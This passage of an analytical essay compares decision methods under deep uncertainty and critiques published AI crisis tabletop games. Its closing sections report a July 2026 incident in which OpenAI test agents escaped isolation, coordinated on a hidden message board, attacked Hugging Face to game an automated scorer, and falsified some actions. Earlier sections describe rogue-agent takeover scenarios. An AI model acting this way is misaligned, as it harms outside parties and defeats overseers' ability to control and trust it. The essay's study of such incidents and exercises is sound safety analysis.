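According to expected-utility theory, people should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Its supporters argue that nobody who has to act can really avoid probabilities, because each choice makes sense only at certain odds. The invented example in the table illustrates their argument with a government that knows the speed of spread and the time needed for diagnosis, but not whether the firms will cooperate.

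| What the government knows | Lowest expected loss | Lowest worst-case loss | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread, cause within a day | B at any chance of refusal | B | B |
| Slow spread, cause after a week | C below 67%, otherwise B | B | C |
| Fast spread, cause within a day | C below 43%, otherwise B | B | B |
| Fast spread, cause after a week | C below 56%, otherwise A | A | C |

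An official who follows the worst-case measure makes the same choices as someone who minimizes expected loss and thinks the firms are more than 67 percent likely to refuse. An official who follows the regret measure chooses as if that probability were between 43 and 56 percent. Both may sincerely say that they have no opinion about what the firms will do. A supporter of expected utility would tell them to state the probabilities their choices imply, so that others can challenge those numbers.

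But a choice reveals the official's odds only if everyone knows how the official values the losses. An official might order a broad shutdown in the last row because a loss of 75 points seems far more than two and a half times as bad as a loss of 30. If the official squares each loss to reflect this, the threshold falls from 56 to 45 percent. The order alone therefore does not show whether the official distrusts the firms or fears very large losses.

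French (2017), in *Cynefin*, writes as a Bayesian, treating probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief, but takes a softer position than most Bayesians. He asks what analysis can do when a group's plausible probabilities for an event run from almost 0 to almost 1, so that calculating with them settles little. He considers, as one option, analyzing several simplified pictures of the world in parallel, but finds that this is not straightforward to justify and that decision makers may struggle to interpret the results.

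The expected-utility critique applies to RDM when people use a robustness measure to make the final choice, but much less when they use RDM to find where a plan fails. The implied odds are also a useful check, because analysts can ask an official who favors C in a fast crisis with a late diagnosis why they think refusal is less than 56 percent likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a good-enough result. In future 5 of the invented example, B loses 40 points and C loses 25, but both meet the target, so the count of successes does not reflect the 15-point difference. The challenge applies to RDM when analysts count successes, but not when they compare regrets. Mogensen and Thorstad look for support for the norm in decision theory and voting theory, and use it to choose between versions of robust satisficing.

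### Searching near a best guess

Info-gap analysis, the approach behind Smithson and Ben-Haim's advice, measures how much error in a best guess a strategy can tolerate. If the best guess for the doubling time in the simple invented model is 12 hours, verifying first tolerates an error of about 4.8 hours.

Sniedovich, in *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty*, calls this method "voodoo decision theory". Under severe uncertainty the best guess is probably badly wrong, yet the analysis examines only the values around it. In the invented model, the tolerance is 4.8 hours whether the plausible doubling times run from 6 to 24 hours or from 6 minutes to a month. Two researchers who applied info-gap to flood planning later assumed that values further from the guess are less likely. That assumption would give a reason to search near the guess, but it is a judgment about likelihood,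 which Ben-Haim had ruled out. Sniedovich does not think the assumption repairs the method.

RDM avoids this objection because it samples the whole range of each factor. Its results change when the range gets wider, which causes the hidden-weights problem. Sniedovich's objection can still apply to a series of games if the organizers play a base case and then change only one assumption at a time, because every game stays close to their original guess.

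### How the framing of a decision shapes the result

Helgeson separates structuring a decision from making the choice. Structuring means listing the options, dividing up the possible futures and describing the outcomes. He argues that as uncertainty deepens, more of the difficulty lies in structuring, which decision theorists have largely neglected.

Helgeson points out that scenario discovery privileges the strategy it starts from, which may make it harder to judge the others fairly. In the invented example, an analysis that starts from C divides the futures by cooperation, while one that starts from B divides them first by speed.

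| Futures with a loss of 40 or less | Firms cooperate | Firms refuse | Slow spread | Fast spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first two columns and the last two summarize the same eight futures. An official who sees only the first two will think C's success clearly depends on the firms, but one who sees only the last two will think B's success clearly depends on the agents being slow and that C is unreliable at any speed.

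Helgeson also describes a study of four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, which compared ways of balancing electricity, irrigation and flood protection for Hanoi. Even subtle changes in how the researchers formulated the problem produced significantly different sets of best operating rules.

This criticism applies to RDM, though analysts can reduce the problem by repeating the analysis from different starting strategies. This is harder for game organizers, who may have no money left to start again from a rival plan after building four plays around the ministry's favorite.

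### Surprises that nobody listed

RDM, like any sweep over listed factors, cannot generate a possibility that nobody listed. In the invented example, a foreign government secretly helping the agents to spread could be such a possibility. The only remedy RDM has is to ask more people and revise the list.

In a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), Schelling wrote that no amount of rigor or imagination lets a person "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He concluded that games can produce insights that analysis, reflection and discussion cannot.

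The remark is true, but it only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that one person needs other people, and a discussion provides those too. Conversable Economist describes a similar benefit of structured economic models, because even a simple model of supply and demand makes people consider causes they would otherwise have missed. Players are limited too, since a group cannot list what would occur to none of its members.

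One way to find out whether players notice more is to compare old games with later events. Brown and Paxson (1975) did this in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* for SAFE, a game about planning American and Soviet military forces that RAND ran six times in 1962. They compared the forces that players had planned over ten years with those the two countries actually built. The main reasons for the differences included unforeseen policy changes and new technologies, and a menu of choices that was too short, which the players had not made up for. SAFE had no role-playing and was not meant to forecast, so it provides little evidence about more open games. Organizers of AI crisis games could still keep their records and make the same comparison later.

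The organizers could run a quicker test before any crisis happens. They would seal a list of every factor and move they can think of, then have two groups play separately while a third group of similar people discusses the same crisis for the same number of hours. Outside experts would remove new ideas that could not happen, without knowing which group each idea came from. If the players added no more feasible ideas than the discussion group, the organizers would have no evidence that playing had helped.

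The overlap between the two groups of players gives a rough idea of how much they missed. Suppose one group adds 8 feasible ideas and the other adds 6, with 4 in common. Mark and recapture, a method biologists use to estimate fish populations, would put the total number of feasible ideas at 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12, of which the groups found 10. This estimate is probably too low, because some ideas are harder to think of than others and the method cannot count ideas that no player would think of.

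The wording of questions may also affect the range of people's estimates. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* describes an experiment on this, which compares asking for "surprising" outcomes with asking for "plausible" or "probable" ones. A wider range could prepare the invented agency for a doubling time it had not expected, but it would not add the foreign government to the list.

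### Do these methods improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched for experiments and found only three, all with students. Two tested the effect of scenario planning on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, students showed less framing bias and reported making better decisions.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports a more relevant comparison. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and great uncertainty, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often. The researchers attributed this largely to that group paying more attention to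 the worst futures.

This is evidence that the presentation changes people's choices. Whether it improves them depends on accepting robustness as the standard. Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* describes the original plan, in which the "correct" decision was to find an adaptive strategy that met the goals across a wide range of assumptions. A supporter of expected utility could object that people who focus on the worst futures are giving them more weight, which is a mistake if those futures are unlikely.

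In *Heart Meets Mind*, Pruyt (2011) tested a model-based game with managers at a Dutch company that runs electricity and gas networks. In groups of three, the managers decided how much of each network to replace or extend. After a trial run, they played seven futures, first without knowing what would happen and then again with a revised strategy. One future continued past trends, while others required large investments in one network and small ones in the other. None contained a big shock, yet every group ran into serious problems, and most players could not beat a simple strategy of reacting to events.

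Pruyt reports that the session was an "eye-opener" for most participants, who agreed that the company should study deep uncertainty further and suggested adaptive strategies. But the organizers had told them at the start that the purpose was to experience deep uncertainty and rethink the company's strategy, so their agreement is weak evidence. The session had no comparison group, and Pruyt does not report whether the company's later investments improved.

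*Gaming the unknown* (Sommerauer, van der Bolt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed figures. 55 master's students at Wageningen University in the Netherlands worked in 11 groups to plan for climate change over 50 simulated years. The game had five rounds and took about an hour and a half. From the second round on, the designers introduced events the students did not expect, including a food crisis and a populist election victory. The students answered surveys before and after the game, but again there was no comparison group.

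| What students wrote about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Political dynamics | 15% | 56% |
| Flexibility and adaptation | 13% | 65% |
| Climate scenarios only | 35% | 15% |

These are large changes, but the students had just played a game in which an election upset their plans, so it is not surprising that more of them mentioned politics. The total number of uncertainties they mentioned roughly doubled, from 79 to 156, while the share they described as inherently unpredictable barely changed, from 44 to 48 percent. Sommerauer and colleagues acknowledge that one researcher coded all the answers, and that students may have inferred the desired response from some questions about flexibility that appeared only in the second survey. About a fifth of the students said the game had not substantially improved their understanding.

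The events surprised the students, but the designers had written them in advance. The game therefore taught students about uncertainties the designers had already listed, and it is not evidence that students can find unlisted ones. Sommerauer and colleagues also warn that awareness of uncertainty does not automatically lead to better decisions, and they did not test whether the students planned better afterwards.

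A direct test would have to measure the teams' decisions. The organizers of the invented game could train half of the teams on several futures and the other half on a single forecast, then compare their losses in new futures under fixed rules. If the teams trained on several futures lost less in every new future, the result would be easy to interpret. More likely, they would do better when the forecast was wrong and worse when it was right. To judge which training was better, the organizers would then have to decide how often they expect forecasts to be wrong.

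## What published AI crisis games support

To judge a published AI crisis game, a reader needs to know what the organizers varied between plays, what they kept fixed, how many plays they ran, who or what ruled on the outcomes, which strategies they compared, and what their report claims. Reports seldom give all of this in one place, and some of the most important details are in footnotes.

### Robot Insurgency

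RAND's Robot Insurgency is a tabletop exercise about a massive cyberattack on the United States. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four plays, which RAND ran over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each play took two hours and required no preparation. Between 11 and 14 people acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator acted as the National Security Advisor.

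In the first turn, the attack strikes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

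The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while working closely with it, so the players also looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

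These discussions support a claim about which factors shape the response to such an attack. The strength of that support depends partly on who took part.

| Participants | Play 1 | Play 2 | Play 3 | Play 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals and staff | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants had government experience of this kind, and 11 of them were in the last play. But a group of nine junior analysts and a separate group of eleven officials both treated the attacker's identity as critical, so the result does not seem to depend on a single professional background.

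RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked the players how to respond to that uncertainty, so their discussion of it was to be expected. It is more informative that the best responses to different culprits could not be pursued together. Readers can check this without trusting the game, since it would be hard for a navy to prepare to confront China while diplomats asked Beijing for emergency access to its networks.

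The exercise provides no evidence about how likely such agents are, because the script put them in all four plays. More plays of the same script would not provide any either. Smith and colleagues do not suggest otherwise. They write that it is unclear what form a loss of control might take, and that they chose the subject because the potential harm is so large.

The exercise also could not show which response works. RAND wrote the second turn in advance, so the agents spread around the world regardless of what the players recommended in the first. Many participants said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent, but they were reacting to how far the agents had already spread in the scenario, which the designers had decided.

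A footnote says that RAND made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action between plays to sharpen the discussion, but it does not list the changes. If a topic came up only in the fourth play, a reader could not tell whether the officials raised it on their own or because the briefing had been revised.

The report does record how common many of the ideas were. In all four plays of the game, players wanted a way to counterattack the agents, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Only one group said that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that the government needed to coordinate its response. This may be the most useful remark in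 the report, because engineers can check it and, if it is right, every plan that relies on calling companies and allies fails.

### How much a no-regret step can cost

The players called a step "no-regret" if they would take it regardless of who was responsible. This is a looser standard than the regret measure used to compare strategies, because a step can make sense in every future and still be much worse than the best response. Suppose the government in the invented example does not know whether a rival state or uncontrolled AI agents started the crisis.

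| Response in the invented example | Loss if a rival state did it | Loss if AI agents did it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize against the rival | 30 | 90 | 65 |
| Ask the rival to help shut down networks | 80 | 25 | 50 |
| Only harden and isolate systems | 50 | 55 | 30 |

Hardening and isolating systems has the smallest maximum regret, but a government that does nothing else will have a regret of at least 20 points whoever is responsible. The step has no regret only when it accompanies the right response without delaying it and does more good than harm in both cases. Isolating a data center that also serves hospitals might not meet these conditions.

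Suppose instead that the government takes the protective steps while it investigates, then chooses the response that fits the culprit, and that the delay adds d points to its loss. It loses 30 + d if the rival did it and 25 + d if the agents did. This is better than only hardening and isolating systems, whoever is responsible, as long as d is less than 20. The value of investigating therefore depends on d. Robot Insurgency showed that players want fast attribution, but it gave no information about the size of d.

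According to another footnote, the RAND team intends to judge which policies are best only after "a sufficiently large number of runs" of a scenario. It also plans to change the exercise for some future groups, which may be able to identify the attacker quickly, face the same attack with better-protected infrastructure, or receive a prepared playbook to criticize.

Comparing groups with and without rapid attribution would show whether it changes what players recommend, but more plays alone would not show whether it leads to a better result. As long as the second turn is the same whatever the players do, no policy can succeed or fail, and the team could judge policies only by the players' opinions. RAND would have to add outcome rules like those that made strategies comparable in the invented example.

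Two other RAND exercises in the same series were played more times and led to a similar kind of conclusion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six plays of a scenario about a Chinese crash program to build AGI. Participants who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favored more aggressive action, while those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten plays with 119 participants of a scenario about an AI-generated virus. Responses again "consistently hinged" on a few judgments, such as whether AI only adds to existing biological threats or transforms them.

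After each play of Robot Insurgency, RAND's analysts searched the notes for the issues on which the players' decisions depended. If they do the same for every scenario, they will find such issues every time, whether they have four plays or ten. The repeated finding that responses depend on key judgments is therefore mostly a product of the method, and only the particular judgments are new information. RAND also plans to combine the scenarios and look for capabilities that are useful in several of them. That list will depend on which crises RAND chose to write, the same problem that skewed the American disaster-planning scenarios toward terrorism.

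Rich Girven of RAND has described the purpose of the series more ambitiously, as testing "whether society can maintain control". Robot Insurgency cannot test this, because society has lost control by the second turn in every play.

### Senior officials, many plays and an AI player

The organizers of other published games recruited more senior players, ran their games many more times, or let the players' decisions change the story. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. A group of academics has been refining Intelligence Rising, a board game about competition between governments and AI companies, since 2019. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced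 AI, runs a tabletop exercise in which one participant plays the AI systems.

| Question | Robot Insurgency | RAND Europe | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varied? | Players, small script changes | Country, players | Players, their moves, dice, the game itself | Players, their moves, the AI's goals, some governments' attitudes |
| What stayed fixed? | The crisis and its second turn | The crisis and its second turn | The competition to build advanced AI | The approach of superintelligence |
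| How many plays? | 4 | 3 | 43 | About 25 for one scenario, others since |
| What decided outcomes? | The script | The script | Facilitators and dice | Facilitators |
| Which strategies did it compare? | None | None | None systematically | None systematically |
| What is the main claim? | Responses depend on the culprit | Governments lack certain preparations | Races tend to emerge | A best guess about how AI will develop |

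In each of the RAND Europe exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The release removed the government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

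These players were much closer to the people who would handle a real crisis than the junior analysts in Robot Insurgency were. Their seniority makes their remarks about government more credible, such as the remark that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were. An official who knew of such an assessment would presumably have mentioned it, and a reader can check with the agencies. The players' seniority doesn't make the story about FlowGPT more likely.

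Several of the issues the exercises identified came directly from the scenario. Officials worried about acting against a national champion because the designers had given them one, and about open-weight models because one arrived in the second turn. Another result came more from the players. Without agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. This is also hard to interpret, because the RAND exercises on which the format is based explicitly ask participants to diagnose the situation. Organizers could test the effect of thresholds by giving one to half the groups in advance and timing how long each group took to make its first decision.

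The game was played only once in each country, so nobody can attribute a difference between the German and French sessions to national policy. Shamir and colleagues sensibly emphasize what the three sessions had in common, but even the number of common issues depends on how they group them, and in their summary they give the number as six but list seven.

Intelligence Rising has a much longer record, and its developers published a paper based on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They discuss the limits of the game and of the study separately. They reported that the technology companies generally end up in a race, and that these companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. They also reported that governments that fall behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader.

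Forty-three plays are enough to distinguish a common pattern from one group's habit. But the data come largely from facilitators' memories, and facilitators probably remember a game that ended in missile strikes better than one that ended in a negotiated agreement. The developers also refined the game over the course of these plays. Facilitators could have spent ten minutes after each game recording on a paper form whether anyone raced, who moved first and what they gave up. This would have let them report how often each pattern occurred instead of saying it "generally" did.

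Even that number would describe only this game. The designers cast the players as competitors in developing advanced AI, so a race is a natural result. The companies' double talk about safety is more interesting, because players told another team one thing and did something else. It shows that people in these roles can slide into such behavior. To learn how often real executives do so, researchers would need internal documents and accounts from former employees.

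Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* went much further, reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. People who were already alarmed designed the game, and people interested in the same risks played most of it, so their agreement is weak support for the alarm. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that races in the game are very sensitive to who holds power in the United States. This more defensible claim is about what the result depends on, and the organizers could test it by assigning different administrations to otherwise similar groups. Gruetzemacher also hoped to bring the game to Washington to help the administration realize it needed some coordination, a use that belongs under "selling an idea" in Hodges's list.

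The AI Futures Project used its exercise as a source of ideas for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario it published in 2025. While preparing the scenario, the group ran the exercise roughly 25 times and collected comments from more than 100 people. It called the scenario a best guess and did not present it as a forecast based on how often such events occur.

Two later plays come closer to comparing futures. In one, the US government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government had these qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. A participant in both attributed the difference to America's advantage in computing power, which left a cautious China with little to offer a determined rival.

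That is a good hypothesis, and part of it can be checked, since analysts can estimate each country's share of the world's computing power. But the two plays do not establish it. The AI player draws the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, so the AIs may have had different goals in the two plays. One organizer also thought China could have played more boldly. The participant doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the game, where persuasion was an important way for the AIs to gain influence. To separate these explanations, the organizers would have to fix the AI's goals, repeat both futures with several groups, and rule on persuasion by more than one standard.

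The same group also uses written scenarios to test policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), it argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. This is a useful first test because a proposal has a serious problem if its own supporters cannot describe it succeeding. But passing proves little, because the writer can choose a future that suits the proposal. In the invented example, if the government would accept a loss of 55 points, all three strategies could pass, since the writer could choose future 1 for B, future 3 for C and future 8 for A. RDM is a harder test because analysts must search for the futures in which a proposal fails.

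### Which assumptions people have since observed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks from a test called ExploitGym, turned off some of its usual safeguards, and intended the agents to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

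The central problem of Robot Insurgency, an attack by an unknown party, occurred almost as written. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in. The company did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day without realizing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI dates the compromise to July 11–13 and its discovery of the connection to July 20, compared with the one week allowed in RAND's script.

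Both of Hugging Face's suggestions were wrong. The attack came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. RAND's players had also considered China, terrorists and a rogue agent, and asked for a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. The July attack was partly both, because OpenAI did not intend it, but the agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. A player who assumed that "accidental" meant harmless, or that "intentional" meant a hostile government, would have chosen the wrong response.

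| Assumption in a game | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| AI agents attack outside systems without instructions to do so (Robot Insurgency) | Observed |
| Nobody knows at first who is responsible (Robot Insurgency) | Observed |
| The agents' motives are unknown (Robot Insurgency) | True at first, but investigators later found a motive |
| The agents spread worldwide and people cannot stop them (Robot Insurgency) | Not observed |
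| Outsiders depend on the developer for information about its model (RAND Europe) | Observed, for independent researchers |
| Criminals use a capable model for attacks on a large scale (RAND Europe) | No evidence either way |
| AI systems gain power by persuading leaders (AI Futures Project) | No evidence either way |

This does not make Robot Insurgency a successful forecast. RAND has also written scenarios about a Chinese crash program and an escaped virus, and if an institute writes enough scenarios, one will probably resemble a real event. The resemblance also stops where the scenario becomes catastrophic. The agents did not kill anyone or take over factories, and Hugging Face shut them out. Nobody has observed the steps between the scenario's first turn and its second, though people who already had the first in mind might easily treat the incident as evidence for the second.

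Other incidents suggest that the behavior was not limited to one company. Anthropic made a similar disclosure in July, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. A game designer can therefore spend less of the briefing defending the premise that agents act without authorization. How often this happens is still unknown, because the public hears little about uneventful runs.

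### What an observed case adds

A script or a human player can only reflect someone's idea of how AI agents behave. In the AI Futures exercise, for example, the AI's moves are evidence of how one well-informed person imagines an AI. The July records provide evidence about actual agents, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This is far more detail than a notetaker can capture in a two-hour exercise.

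Few game designers would have written the motive these agents had. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the other agents. A game that gave each agent the goal of maximizing its own score would not have revealed this behavior, even if it were played a thousand times.

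Small practical details can change a plan just as much. According to Fortune (2026), most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed, but together they gradually opened a path into the company's systems. An umpire who ruled on each attempt separately might reasonably have decided that the attack would fail. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters rejected the material because it contained real attack commands, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. In the RAND Europe exercises, an open-weight model appeared only as a threat, so a cabinet that restricted such models would not have learned that it was also taking a tool away from some defenders.

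The incident also calls for a change to the simple model in the invented example. In that model, the number of machines grows because the agents copy themselves. In July, the number of agents on the message board grew as OpenAI started new batches and more agents found the board. A designer who modeled that process would give the developer a new option, to stop launching agents, and might find that it works better than any sweep of infected machines.

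People also made decisions under real pressure, which a game can only imitate. On June 27, about two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using a software repository as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, the company found that agents had gained administrator access to the repository, and it took the repository offline. It resumed the tests on July 7. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to shut systems down. The two situations differ greatly, since the players already knew of 26 deaths, but the contrast fits League and Dawson's suspicion that games encourage action.

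A single real case also has limits. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have gone further under other circumstances, and whether training caused the behavior. The July investigation established important conditions, including the missing safeguards and the impossible tasks. It did not cover the role of training, the agents' willingness to do worse, or whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. A designer who moves the July agents into an ordinary office, with normal safeguards and feasible tasks, should state that this is a new assumption.

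The records are also imperfect. OpenAI supplied them, set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified actions, apparently as small tests. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

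Even so, the incident gives game designers a real decision to compare with their players' decisions, which they had lacked. Organizers could disguise the details of the June 27 alert, present it to ten groups of security staff who do not recognize it, and ask each group whether to stop the test. If eight of the ten stopped it, the organizers would have a reason to be cautious about interpreting the next AI crisis game in which every group orders a shutdown. They could not conclude that games exaggerate people's readiness to act, because OpenAI's staff might have been unusually relaxed that day. They could repeat the comparison after each new incident for which a company publishes who knew what, and when.
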